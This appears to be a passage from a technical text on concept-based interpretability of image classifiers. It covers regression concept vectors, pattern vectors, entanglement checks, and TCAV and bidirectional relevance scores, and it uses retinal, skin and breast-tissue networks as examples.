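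A flattened vector has a separate weight for every position, so it can represent "curved vessels on the left" when the analyst wanted "curved vessels". Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, provide a way to check. They fold the vector back into the shape of the layer and compute a spatial norm at each position:

norm(x, y) = √(Σₖ v(x, y, k)²)

where k runs over the channels. Displayed as a heatmap, the norms show which positions can contribute most to the sensitivity. A plain average of the weights would be misleading. If the weights at one position are 0.6 and −0.6, their average is zero, but a gradient of (1, −1) there contributes 1.2 to the sensitivity. The norm at that position is 0.85.

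Nicolson and colleagues worked with concept activation vectors (CAVs), but the same calculation applies to regression vectors. They fitted vectors for "red" using artificial pictures of coloured shapes. When the red shapes were on one side only, the norms were high on that side. When the shapes could be anywhere, the norms were even on average. For "striped" in photographs, the norms were also even on average, but each vector had its own patchy pattern, which depended on the random images used as the contrast. An analyst who fits a single flattened vector may therefore get a patchy one.

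They also applied the check to a melanoma classifier. The norms for medical features were highest in the centre, which makes sense because the photographs are centred on the lesion. The norms for "dark borders" were high only along the top edge, which suggested that the example images had most of their dark borders there. Randomly flipping the images before refitting made the vector better at recognising dark borders in unseen images, although the norms hardly changed. The retinal training images already included flipped and rotated copies, which should reduce any such bias in a vector fitted to them.

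### Checks with a known answer

Researchers can check the fit by repeating it with random numbers in place of the concept measures. Graziani and colleagues did this for a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. R² was zero or below for random values, compared with 0.91 for the digits' eccentricity and perimeter and 0.95 for their area. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019) explains why such controls are useful in general: the better a fitted model can memorise arbitrary answers, the less informative its score is about the activations.

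The check can also detect leakage between the fitting and test images. The analyst gives each original image a random value and assigns the same value to all its rotated and flipped copies. If R² on the test images is then clearly above zero, copies of the same image are probably in both sets.

A second check uses two measures with a fixed relationship. The digit images contain only black and white pixels once a threshold has been applied, so every extra black pixel means one fewer white pixel. The two concept vectors should therefore point in exactly opposite directions, and Graziani and colleagues report an angle of 180 degrees. (Their discussion gives 174 degrees, which is the angle their results list for a different pair, eccentricity and perimeter, so this is probably a slip.)

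This second check tests the code more than the network. Once the analyst subtracts the means, the white-pixel measures are the black-pixel measures with the sign reversed, so least squares reverses the sign of every weight. The two vectors would be 180 degrees apart even if the activations were pure noise, so that angle isn't evidence that the network represents pixel counts. Any other angle would reveal a programming error, such as a missing constant in the regression.

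Repeating the fit can also show that no useful direction exists. In the 2018 breast study, R² for the Euler number, a shape measure, averaged close to zero and varied widely between runs. Graziani and colleagues concluded that the Euler number's vectors might be random directions. They also got a poor fit for eccentricity, and they dropped both measures in their 2020 paper.

### Choosing a layer

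The layer's activations should predict the measure well on unseen images, and the layer should be late enough in the network that they matter for the output. Nicolson and colleagues prefer layers near the end, because earlier ones may carry more information that is irrelevant to the decision. They used only layers where the concept classifier reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out images, but regression has no equivalent threshold.

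Layers close to the output can be unsuitable for fitting the concept vector. If only linear operations separate a layer from the logits, the gradient of a logit is the same for every image, and so is the sensitivity. Every TCAV score is then exactly 0 or 1, and the bidirectional relevance score divides by a standard deviation of zero. The 2019 retinopathy study computed its scores at Mixed5c, the output of the last Inception module. In the standard design, only average pooling and a linear layer separate Mixed5c from the logits, so any variation in sensitivity between images would have to come from the softmax.

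R² is also an incomplete guide to the best layer. It rose towards the deeper layers in the 2019 study, but in 2020 the pooled fits for average point diameter peaked early, at Mixed3b. Part of a rise with depth may come from the grades themselves. Vessel curvature differs between the grades, so a regression can predict some of it from the grade alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*, found that a network's classes become easier to separate with a flat boundary at each successive layer. Fitting the vector at several layers and reporting all the results is safer than choosing only the layer with the highest R², especially since the sign of a sensitivity can differ between layers.

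### A high R² shows only that the feature can be decoded

In the retinal network, 64 averages from the first layer gave an R² of 0.72 for average point diameter, compared with 0.76 at Mixed5c, near the output. First-layer filters typically detect simple edges, and this network had been trained on everyday photographs before it was adapted to retinas. Most of the information about vessel width was therefore available before any processing specific to retinopathy. This is unsurprising because the input is a black-and-white vessel map, and the area and edges of the vessels together largely determine their average width.

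In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) trained one network to sort 5,640 texture pictures into their true categories and another to memorise randomly assigned labels. They then fitted vectors for 17 measures of colour and texture in both networks. For seven measures, including contrast and the amount of orange, R² was clearly lower in the memorising network. For nine others, including the amount of green and the angular second moment, R² did not differ significantly. The remaining measure, the amount of white, was easy to predict in both networks from early in training.

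The memorising network can't have learned that green helps to identify a texture, because its labels had nothing to do with the pictures, but the fits for those nine measures look much the same as in a network that learned the real task. The paper suggests that the memorising network used colour and texture to tell the pictures apart while memorising them. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, label errors didn't affect how well the first layer encoded simple shape measures, but did reduce R² in deeper layers.

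The paper also compared both trained networks with an untrained one. On 376 unseen pictures, the squared prediction errors were less than 0.3 for the trained networks and hundreds of thousands or more for the untrained one. Errors that large suggest that the regression itself was unstable, so they don't show that an untrained network carries no information about colour. A ridge fit would have made a fairer comparison.

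A low R² is just as easy to overinterpret. A network can encode a feature in a non-linear way that a linear regression misses, a limitation acknowledged in the 2019 retinopathy study. The measure may also be noisy, or the concept set may be too small for the regression to find the direction.

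## Checking that the vector follows the named feature

A regression can predict vessel curvature perfectly on unseen images and still give a misleading concept vector. It weights the activations to predict curvature as well as possible, which may involve subtracting signals unrelated to curvature. A sensitivity calculation needs the direction in which the activations move when curvature increases. This direction can be very different from the regression's weights, and a class output may respond to changes along only one of the two.

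### Regression weights and patterns

Subtract the mean from every activation and from the concept measure c. Write **K** for the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of activations varies together, and cov(**a**, c) for the list of covariances between each activation and the measure. At the least-squares solution, the prediction errors have zero covariance with every activation, because otherwise a change in the weights would reduce them further. This gives

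cov(**a**, c) − **Kw** = 0, so **w** = **K**⁻¹ cov(**a**, c)

The pattern vector comes from running the regression in the opposite direction. For each activation, the analyst fits a line that predicts the activation from the feature. The slopes of these lines form the vector

**p** = cov(**a**, c) / var(c)

Each entry of the pattern is the average change in one activation when the feature rises by one unit. The weights and the pattern use the same covariances, but the weights also multiply them by **K**⁻¹. If all activations varied equally and independently, this multiplication would change only the vector's length. In a trained network, activations usually correlate and differ in scale, so the two vectors point in different directions.

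Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues worked out this distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). In one of their examples, a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates. But a decoder can put a large weight on a site that carries only noise, because subtracting that noise makes the signal at another site clearer.

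An analyst who already has regression weights can convert them by multiplying by **K**, as *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* did for classifiers of brain scans. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* applied the conversion to age, a continuous measure, using the covariance of each input with the predicted age. For ordinary least squares, predicted and actual values give the same covariances on the images used for the fit. With ridge regression the covariances differ, and using the actual measure is simpler.

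### An example with two activations

The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Let c be the feature and d an unrelated signal, each with a variance of 1, and suppose a layer has the two activations

(a₁, a₂) = (c + d, d)

The activations have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Their covariances with c are 1 and 0. The formula gives regression weights of (1, −1), and R² is 1 because a₁ − a₂ equals c. The pattern vector is (1, 0).

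If c rises by one while d stays the same, the activations move by (1, 0), which is the pattern. A step of (1, −1) along the regression vector raises c by two and lowers d by one. The sensitivity along the regression vector therefore combines the classifier's response to an increase in c with its response to a decrease in d.

A model with the output a₁ + a₂ = c + 2d depends on c, but its gradient is (1, 1), so its sensitivity along the regression vector is 1 − 1 = 0. A model with the output −a₂ = −d does not depend on c, but its gradient is (0, −1), so its sensitivity along the regression vector is +1. The pattern vector gives the correct sensitivities, 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

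The pattern vector no longer points in the direction of c when c and d correlate. If their correlation is 0.5, the covariances of the activations with c are 1.5 and 0.5, so the pattern is (1.5, 0.5). This is the direction of c, (1, 0), plus half the direction of d, (1, 1), because images with a higher c tend to have a higher d as well. The regression vector is still (1, −1).

| Model output | True response to c | Regression vector | Pattern, c and d unrelated | Pattern, correlation 0.5 |
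|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ + a₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −a₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

These are the sensitivities before the vectors are scaled to length one. Scaling changes the size of the sensitivities but not their sign. When the signals are correlated, the pattern doubles the response of the model that uses c and gives a negative response for the model that ignores c.

R² doesn't warn of the problem, and choosing a vector by its R² can make it worse. In the uncorrelated version of the example, ridge regression on 100 images gives these results:

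| Penalty λ | Vector, length one | R² on unseen images | Angle to the true direction of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.00 | 45° |
| 100 | (0.89, −0.45) | 0.60 | 27° |
| 1,000 | (1.00, −0.09) | 0.16 | 5° |

A large penalty outweighs the differences between the entries of **K**, so the ridge vector turns towards the pattern. Its predictions also get worse, partly because the penalty shrinks them towards the mean. An analyst who tuned λ for the highest R² would choose zero and get the worst direction of the three. With real data, noise makes some penalty helpful for prediction too, but the λ with the highest R² may not give the best direction.

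Regression vectors also depend on the scale of each activation. Suppose the network multiplied a₁ by ten and divided it by ten in the next layer, which would leave every output unchanged. The regression weights would become (0.1, −1) and the first model's gradient (0.1, 1), so that model's sensitivity would change from 0 to −0.99. The pattern would become (10, 0), and its product with the gradient would still be 1.

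### Tests against known directions

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, which they revised in 2025, tested whether this matters in image networks. They built three datasets in which they could add or remove a concept:

- In a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanomas.
- In 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, labelled by bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups.
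- They generated synthetic birds in ten classes. A single part, such as a red wing of a particular shape, defined each class, and the other parts varied at random.

Running two versions of an image through a network, one with the concept and one without, shows how the concept shifts the activations. Pahde and colleagues compared this shift with each concept vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In VGG16, a standard network with 13 convolutional layers, the pattern vector was closer to the direction of the shift than the classifier weights were, at every layer and in all three datasets. The classifier weights were better at telling images with the concept from images without it. Two other network designs gave the same overall result. Rescaling the activations before the fit brought the classifier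 weights closer to the direction of the shift, but not as close as the pattern vectors.

The choice of vector also changed the TCAV scores. In a two-dimensional simulation, Pahde and colleagues used a model whose output didn't depend on the concept. The sensitivity stayed at zero when measured along the pattern, but along the classifier weights it changed with the direction of the unrelated signal, so using the weights could produce almost any estimate of the concept's influence.

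In the bird images, the network has to use the part that defines each class, because no other part is informative. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5, the value for no consistent influence. Pahde and colleagues measured each score's distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. The pattern vector reached this maximum in VGG16 and in EfficientNet-B0, another standard network, while the vectors from four kinds of linear classifier fell short. In a third network, ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. Maps of the sensitivity at each image position suggest that noise caused the classifier vectors' lower results. For one wing in VGG16, the vector picked up so much noise elsewhere in the image that the total sensitivity was negative.

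The distance from 0.5 ignores the sign, so a vector pointing exactly backwards would also get a perfect result. The patterns probably don't point backwards, because the sensitivity maps that Pahde and colleagues show are positive on the correct part of the bird, but these maps cover only a few examples.

Pahde and colleagues consider classifier weights better for deciding whether a concept is present. Their example is a concept bottleneck model, which converts activations into concept scores and classifies the image from those scores. For a continuous measure such as curvature, the same reasoning suggests using regression to find out how well a layer predicts the measure, and the pattern to compute how a class output responds to it.

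All the concept labels in these tests were binary. With such labels, the pattern is the average activations of images with the concept minus the average of those without it. The formula also works for a continuous measure, but it then assumes that each activation changes linearly with the feature. If an activation rises from slight to moderate curvature and falls again for severe curvature, its covariance with curvature could be near zero even though it depends strongly on curvature. Pahde and colleagues list non-binary labels as future work.

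A similar test is feasible for the retinopathy network because software can redraw its vessel maps. An analyst could draw the same vessels at several levels of curvature, keeping their width constant, and compare the resulting shifts in activations with the regression vector and the pattern. Changing the curvature would still change the vessels' length, their end points, or both.

### When clinical features rise together

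Curvature, tortuosity and dilation don't vary independently the way the bird parts did. An eye with a more severe grade usually has higher values on all three, so a vector fitted for curvature may also encode dilation, or severity in general. This is entanglement, the problem that the correlation of 0.5 caused in the example above.

The choice of concept set can create such a correlation even where none exists within a grade. Suppose that curvature and width are unrelated among normal eyes and among eyes with plus disease, but that both average two standard deviations higher in plus disease. In a set with equal numbers of each, curvature and width have a correlation of 0.5. The concept set in Graziani and colleagues' 2020 paper had this composition. Nicolson and colleagues list that paper among the studies that would have benefited from a check for entanglement.

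Pattern vectors are still affected by which features tend to occur together. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed pattern vectors for 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. The vectors for "high cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" pointed in similar directions because these attributes often occur together. The vectors for moustaches and make-up, which rarely occur together, pointed in opposing directions.

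### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues used their artificial pictures of shapes to study entanglement. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. They trained a second on pictures in which only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be other colours, and a third on pictures in which all triangles, and no other shapes, were red. They then fitted CAVs for each colour, shape and texture.

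The cosine similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" reflected the training data. The vectors showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as vectors from repeated fits of the same concept. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarities, so a vector for "red" also partly represents "not blue" and "not green".

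The researchers next computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that it probably didn't use red and that the high score for "red" came from the entangled vector.

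Their conclusion is plausible, but the accuracy figure supports it less than it appears to. The network classifies striped triangles of every colour correctly, which shows that it doesn't need red, but it could still use red as an additional clue. When only triangles are red, every striped red shape is a striped triangle, so using red would cause no mistakes on such pictures. Testing the network on striped red squares would distinguish the two explanations. The same ambiguity affects a retinal network with a high sensitivity to vessel width. The width vector may encode curvature, or the network may have learned to use width itself because width and curvature rose together in its training images.

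### Opposite findings with similar vectors

Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for their melanoma classifier using a medical image collection in which experts had labelled 12 clinical findings. For several findings, the labels distinguish a regular or typical form, an irregular or atypical form, and absence. The researchers used 70 images per concept. The concept classifiers were right only 50 to 65% of the time when separating these images from random ones, and 60 to 75% of the time when separating them from images without the finding.

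Unexpectedly, the most similar pairs of vectors in the second set were often those for findings with opposite meanings. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular blood vessels and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This didn't happen with random images as the contrast, so the researchers suspected that the shared set of "absent" images was responsible.

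A vector that runs from "no visible vessels" to "irregular vessels" reflects the presence of vessels as well as their irregularity, so it could partly follow a feature other than the one it is named for. The vector for regular vessels also reflects their presence. Comparing irregular vessels directly with regular ones would remove this shared part. A retinal concept set of only normal eyes and eyes with plus disease has a similar weakness.

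Irregular and atypical findings had high TCAV scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores were consistent across layers. Nicolson and colleagues still decided that neither set of clinical vectors could support a meaningful score. A score that matches clinical expectations is therefore poor evidence that a vector follows its named feature, especially in medicine, where signs of the same disease tend to raise the same class output.

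### Comparing vectors with one another

Nicolson and colleagues recommend tabulating the cosine similarities between all the concept vectors and comparing them with what is known about the features. For the retinal measures, the vectors for curvature and tortuosity should be similar, and the vectors for two width measures should be more similar to each other than to the curvature vector. If the vectors don't meet these expectations, the analyst has a reason not to interpret the sensitivities.

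The table is easy to misread because two independent features can have similar directions. In the two-activation example, the true directions of c and d are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71, even when the signals are unrelated. Their regression vectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of −0.71, whether or not c and d correlate. A table of regression vectors could therefore show curvature and width as opposed even if they rise together in every group of patients.

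Comparing the cosines of pattern vectors across concept sets is more informative. The cosine between the patterns for c and d is 0.96 when c and d correlate at 0.5, and 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. If the patterns for curvature and width were much more similar in a mixed set of normal and plus eyes than within either grade, the excess similarity would probably come from how the analyst assembled the set.

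Nicolson and colleagues formally define a vector for one concept as entangled with another concept if images containing the other concept score higher along the vector, where the score is the dot product of the activations and the vector. This definition is useful for reading a concept from the activations, but a sensitivity depends on what a step along the vector changes. In the uncorrelated example, the score along the pattern (1, 0) is c + d, which rises with d, so the pattern would count as entangled even though a step along it changes only c. The score along the regression vector is c alone, so that vector would not count as entangled even though a step along it changes d.

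### Forcing the vectors apart

Erogullari and colleagues propose adjusting all the concept vectors together until they are at right angles. Their procedure minimises

L = L(fit) + α L(orth)

where L(fit) is the error of the pattern fits and L(orth) is the sum of the squared cosines between different vectors. The weight α sets how much the angles count. At α = 0 the vectors stay as they were, and at very large values they become little more than random directions at right angles.

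The researchers tested this on the celebrity photographs and on synthetic birds, where 70% of the birds with a given beak also had a particular tail. After 300 training rounds, the vectors in both datasets were at or near right angles to each other, and the vectors still separated images with each concept from images without it almost as well as before. The researchers recommend monitoring this separation and stopping training when it begins to worsen.

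The result doesn't show that the adjusted vectors are closer to the true directions. In the two-activation example, the true directions are 45 degrees apart, so forcing a right angle must move at least one vector away from its true direction. The risk is greater for features that partly measure the same thing, such as curvature and the tortuosity index CTI, which both increase when a vessel bends more. There is no reason to expect a network to encode such features at right angles.

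### Holding other features fixed

A more direct remedy is to include the other measured features when fitting the pattern. For each activation aₖ, the analyst fits

aₖ = pₖc + qₖd + constant + error

and keeps only the slopes pₖ. If c is curvature and d is width, these slopes describe how the activations change with curvature among images of equal width. In the correlated example, they give (1, 0), the correct direction, where the simple pattern gave (1.5, 0.5). The analyst can add more features as further terms in the same equation.

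Noise in the measurement of the other feature weakens the correction. If half the variation in measured width is noise, the fit in the example gives (1.29, 0.29), which removes less than half of the error. The correction can't remove a feature that nobody measured, such as blur or vessel density.

When two features are strongly correlated, little independent variation is left for estimating each slope. If curvature and tortuosity have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance in curvature remains once tortuosity is fixed. With the same scatter in the activations, the uncertainty of each slope is 2.3 times as large as for unrelated features. Repeating the fit on different samples of eyes shows whether the vector is stable.

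Holding the disease grade fixed is meant to stop the curvature vector from carrying disease in general, but it can replace a positive correlation between curvature and width with a negative one. This can happen because graders look at both features when they assign the grade. Among eyes graded pre-plus, one with very curved vessels is likely to have less dilation, since otherwise the grader might have called it plus.

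In the extreme case where the grade is exactly c + d, every rise in c at a fixed grade means an equal fall in d, and the fitted pattern is (0, −1). The model with the output −a₂, which ignores c, then has a sensitivity of +1. Real grades are coarse and graders are inconsistent, so the effect should be weaker. Including width in the equation as well as grade protects against this effect, as long as curvature still varies enough when both are fixed.

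### Fitting within a grade and matching images

The analyst can also fit the vector on one grade at a time instead of adding grade to an equation. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend this for unwanted features such as watermarks. If a watermark is more common in one class, a vector fitted across classes also contains the real differences between the classes. Fitting within a single class should largely cancel those differences, as long as the images with and without the watermark otherwise represent that class equally well.

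Delzer and Bender used binary labels, but the idea also applies to curvature. In the set where curvature correlated with width only because normal and plus eyes differ, fitting on normal eyes alone would give the correct direction, and so would fitting on plus eyes alone. A clear disagreement between the two directions would suggest that something else still affects the vector, or that the network encodes curvature differently in diseased eyes.

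Fitting within one grade narrows the range of curvature and leaves fewer distinct eyes, so the slopes are less certain. Graders' decisions affect which eyes are in each grade, so the negative correlation described above can also appear within a single grade.

To control for width and grade together, the analyst pairs images that have the same grade and nearly the same average vessel width but different curvature. For each pair, dividing the difference in activations by the difference in curvature gives an estimate of the direction. The analyst averages these estimates, giving more weight to pairs that differ more in curvature. To check whether the matching worked, the analyst compares all the other measures, including image quality, between the higher-curvature and lower-curvature images in the pairs.

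Matching discards every image without a suitable partner, and those are often the most severe cases, in which all the features are high at once. It also can't separate features that almost always vary together. If a collection contains too few eyes with similar CTI but different curvature, the data can't support separate vectors for the two measures, though the analyst can still report one sensitivity for vessel bending as a whole.

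## Computing and summarising sensitivity

With a concept vector in hand, the analyst returns to the classifier and computes the sensitivity of class k for each image **x**, the dot product of the logit's gradient and the vector:

S(**x**) = ∇hₖ(**a**) · **v**

Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient of the logit with respect to the chosen layer's activations. The same gradient is used for every concept.

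A vector fitted on average-pooled activations has one entry per channel, but the gradient has one entry per channel and position. The simplest way to raise a channel's average by 0.1 is to raise the channel by 0.1 everywhere, so the analyst sums each channel's gradient over all positions before taking the dot product. Averaging the gradient instead would make every sensitivity at res5a, which has 7 by 7 positions, 49 times smaller but leave the signs unchanged. Max pooling has no equally natural rule because the maximum is at a different position in each image.

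### Sign, size and units

The sign of a sensitivity shows whether the logit increases or decreases along the concept vector, and its magnitude is the rate of change in logits per unit of distance in activation space. This unit has no clinical meaning and changes from layer to layer.

Scaling every concept vector to length one makes all the steps equally long in activation space, but the steps can still change the clinical features by different amounts relative to their normal variation. Suppose the curvature regression has the weights (0.04, 0.03) from the earlier example, with a length of 0.05. A step of length one along the curvature vector then raises predicted curvature by 0.05. If curvature has a standard deviation of 0.01 across eyes, that is an increase of five standard deviations. If the width weights have a length of 16 pixels and width has a standard deviation of 0.8 pixels, a step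 of length one along the width vector raises predicted width by 20 standard deviations.

*Concept Gradient* (2022) offers a way to put features on a common scale. It multiplies the output's gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the concept's gradient, which here is the shortest step in activation space that raises the concept by one unit. For a linear regression with weights **w**, that step is **w**/‖**w**‖². Multiplying by the feature's standard deviation, sd(c), gives

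output change per standard deviation = S × sd(c) / ‖**w**‖

| Feature | S, unit-length vector | Length of weights | Standard deviation | Logits per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Width | 0.50 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.50 × 0.8 / 16 = 0.025 |

Width has twice the sensitivity of curvature along unit-length vectors, but only half the effect for a typical difference between eyes.

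Ridge regression distorts this rescaling. If the penalty halves all the weights, the direction stays the same but the rescaled effect doubles. The pattern vector **p** avoids the problem because it is already the change in activations per unit of the feature. The effect per standard deviation is therefore ∇h · **p** × sd(c), provided that **p** is kept at its original length.

The standard deviation also depends on which eyes the analyst includes. If a set has equal numbers of normal and plus eyes, and the averages of the two grades are two within-grade standard deviations apart, the overall standard deviation is 1.41 times the within-grade one. Every rescaled effect grows by the same factor, so a report should state which set of eyes it used.

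A rescaled effect is still a linear extrapolation from a gradient. The analyst can check it by moving the activations by the full step, running the remaining layers and measuring how much the logit changes. It also helps to compare the effect with the gaps between logits. If the plus logit is 2 below the normal logit and only the plus logit moves, an effect of 0.05 per standard deviation would close the gap only if curvature changed by 40 standard deviations, a larger difference than occurs in real eyes.

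### Logit or probability

The analyst can take the gradient of a probability instead of a logit. Graziani and colleagues used the probability of tumour for their breast tissue network, which has a single output. In their 2020 paper, they switched to logits for networks with several classes, and later work such as *E-TCAV* (2026) also uses logits.

In a network with one output, the two sensitivities differ by a factor that depends on the probability p:

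probability sensitivity = p(1 − p) × logit sensitivity

A logit sensitivity of 0.4 corresponds to a probability sensitivity of 0.1 at p = 0.5, but only 0.004 at p = 0.99. An average of probability sensitivities therefore mostly reflects images with p near 0.5, which makes it useful for studying what could change a borderline prediction. The logit is the better choice for finding out which features count as evidence for a class, because its sensitivity doesn't shrink just because the prediction is confident.

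With one output, the two sensitivities normally have the same sign because the factor p(1 − p) is never negative. For a very confident prediction, though, a computer may round the factor to exactly zero. With three grades, the signs can differ because softmax makes each probability depend on all three logits.

### The TCAV score

An analyst with hundreds of sensitivities per class needs a summary, such as the TCAV score, the fraction of them that are positive.

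*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) interprets a score near 1 as a shift towards the class, a low score as a strong negative effect, and a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect. *Probing the Probes* (2025) computed the score for the concept "dog" in all 1,000 classes of a standard photograph classifier. Scores were clearly high for the dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes.

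A score of 0 is as consistent as a score of 1, but in the opposite direction. In the network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the scores for the digit "one" were 1 for eccentricity and 0 for area and perimeter. The two zeros mean that no image had a positive sensitivity to area or perimeter. Unless those sensitivities were exactly zero, larger digits consistently counted against "one", as they should, even though Graziani and colleagues write that TCAV identified only eccentricity as relevant.

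The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity, so strong and weak responses count equally. If 60 images have a sensitivity of +0.01 and 40 have a sensitivity of −1, the score is 0.6, which suggests a mildly positive influence even though the mean sensitivity is −0.39.

Counting signs also makes the score unstable for features with little influence. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the true sensitivity for an image is zero. The fitted vector always contains some noise, so the estimate lands slightly above or below zero, with equal probability. A larger concept set brings the estimate closer to zero but does not change these odds.

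Their alternative replaces each vote of 0 or 1 with a number in between:

vote = Φ(S/τ)

Here τ is the uncertainty in that image's sensitivity due to noise in the concept vector, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. With τ = 0.04, a sensitivity of 0.02 gets a vote of Φ(0.02/0.04) = 0.69, and a sensitivity of 0.2 gets practically 1. Under the method's assumptions, the vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive. To find τ, the analyst estimates the covariance matrix **Σ** of the concept vector, for example from repeated fits, and computes τ² = **g**ᵀ**Σg**, where **g** is the image's gradient.

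Schnoor and colleagues tested this on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten classes, drawing new concept vectors 250 times in each setting. The ordinary TCAV score varied most between draws. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the smooth version matters mainly for borderline features. It also can't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction. The votes matched a reference direction less well when it gave each bird species equal weight, because the original vectors partly reflected which species tend to have an attribute.

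### The bidirectional relevance score

Graziani and colleagues introduced the bidirectional relevance score in 2018 because the TCAV score does not take the size of the sensitivities into account. It is

Br = R² × μ / σ

where μ is the mean sensitivity over the images and σ is its standard deviation. The sign of μ gives the direction of the influence. After computing Br for several concepts, the researchers divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so the results lie between −1 and 1. One concept always ends up at −1 or 1, even if every concept has a weak influence, and adding a concept to the list can change all the other scores.

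The 2020 paper states that Br adds information about the magnitude of the influence. Three made-up sets of sensitivities put this to the test:

| Sensitivities | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean / standard deviation | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 1 |

The first two sets give the same result, although the sensitivities in the second are 100 times larger, because multiplying every sensitivity by a constant scales μ and σ equally. The third set's mean is 53 times the first's, but its ratio μ/σ is only about an eighth as large. At equal R², Br is higher when sensitivities are more consistent between images, and it does not depend on their overall size.

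The length of the concept vector also cancels out, so differences in the features' units don't affect Br. Br measures how reliably a feature shifts the output in one direction, much like a signal-to-noise ratio.

The TCAV score, the share of sensitivities above zero, measures something similar to the ratio μ/σ. If the sensitivities are normally distributed, the score is Φ(μ/σ), so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a TCAV score of 0.69, a ratio of 1 to 0.84 and a ratio of 2 to 0.98. The ratio can still distinguish between features when their TCAV scores are almost 1. Otherwise, the two summaries differ mainly when the distribution is skewed.

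Br also depends on whether sensitivity is computed on the logit or the probability. Suppose three images each have a logit sensitivity of 1 and have tumour probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Their probability sensitivities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is 0.95. For the logit sensitivities, this ratio is undefined because the standard deviation is zero.

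### Multiplying by R²

The factor R² is meant to reduce Br for concepts whose vectors are unreliable. In the 2018 study, it did so for the Euler number, which was poorly fitted and had a Br close to zero. However, it also reduces Br for a feature that the network uses but the regression decodes poorly.

Suppose vessel width has a ratio μ/σ of 3 and an R² of 0.2, while curvature has a ratio of 1 and an R² of 0.8. Br is 0.6 for width and 0.8 for curvature, so curvature ranks first although the response to width is three times as consistent. The low R² for width might come from errors in measuring vessel edges, which don't affect how the network grades eyes. A reader who sees only a Br near zero can't tell whether the output doesn't respond to the feature or the regression failed to find the feature.

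R² on unseen images can also be negative. With an R² of −0.5 and a ratio of 2, Br is −1, which would indicate a strong negative influence even though the sensitivities are mostly positive. An analyst should therefore drop any concept with an R² of zero or below before computing Br.

### When every image has the same sensitivity

Near the output, as mentioned earlier, a logit's sensitivity can be the same for every image. If only averaging and one linear layer follow the chosen layer, the logit is

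h = b + u₁ā₁ + u₂ā₂ + …

where ā₁ is the average of the first channel, u₁ is its weight in the linear layer, and so on. The derivative of the logit along a pooled concept vector **v** is **u** · **v**, which contains no activations.

For example, if b = 0, **u** = (2, −1) and **v** = (0.8, 0.6), an image with channel averages of (1, 3) has a logit of −1, and one with averages of (4, 0) has a logit of 8. Despite their very different logits, both images have a sensitivity of 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so a step of 0.1 along **v** raises each logit by 0.1.

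Br is then undefined because the standard deviation should be zero, but in practice rounding errors may leave a value of perhaps 0.00000001, and the software reports a Br in the millions. Dividing all the scores by this Br would make every other concept look irrelevant. The TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, so even an irrelevant concept can't get 0.5 from a single vector. The analyst should report the one sensitivity for each class, or move to an earlier layer.

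Using the probability restores some variation, but in a network with one output this variation is unrelated to the concept. For a given concept, each image's sensitivity is p(1 − p) times the same constant. The ratio μ/σ therefore has the same absolute value for every concept, and Br ranks the concepts by R² alone.

This may have happened in the handwritten digit test, where the network had one hidden layer followed by a single output. If the vectors came from the hidden layer's output, the R² values of 0.95 for area and 0.91 for eccentricity and perimeter would give scaled Br scores of −1 for area, about 0.96 for eccentricity and about −0.96 for perimeter. Graziani and colleagues report −1, 0.92 and −0.92. The match isn't exact, but the small differences in size between the three features' scores probably reflect the regression fits more than how much the network relies on each feature.

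### The breast tissue results

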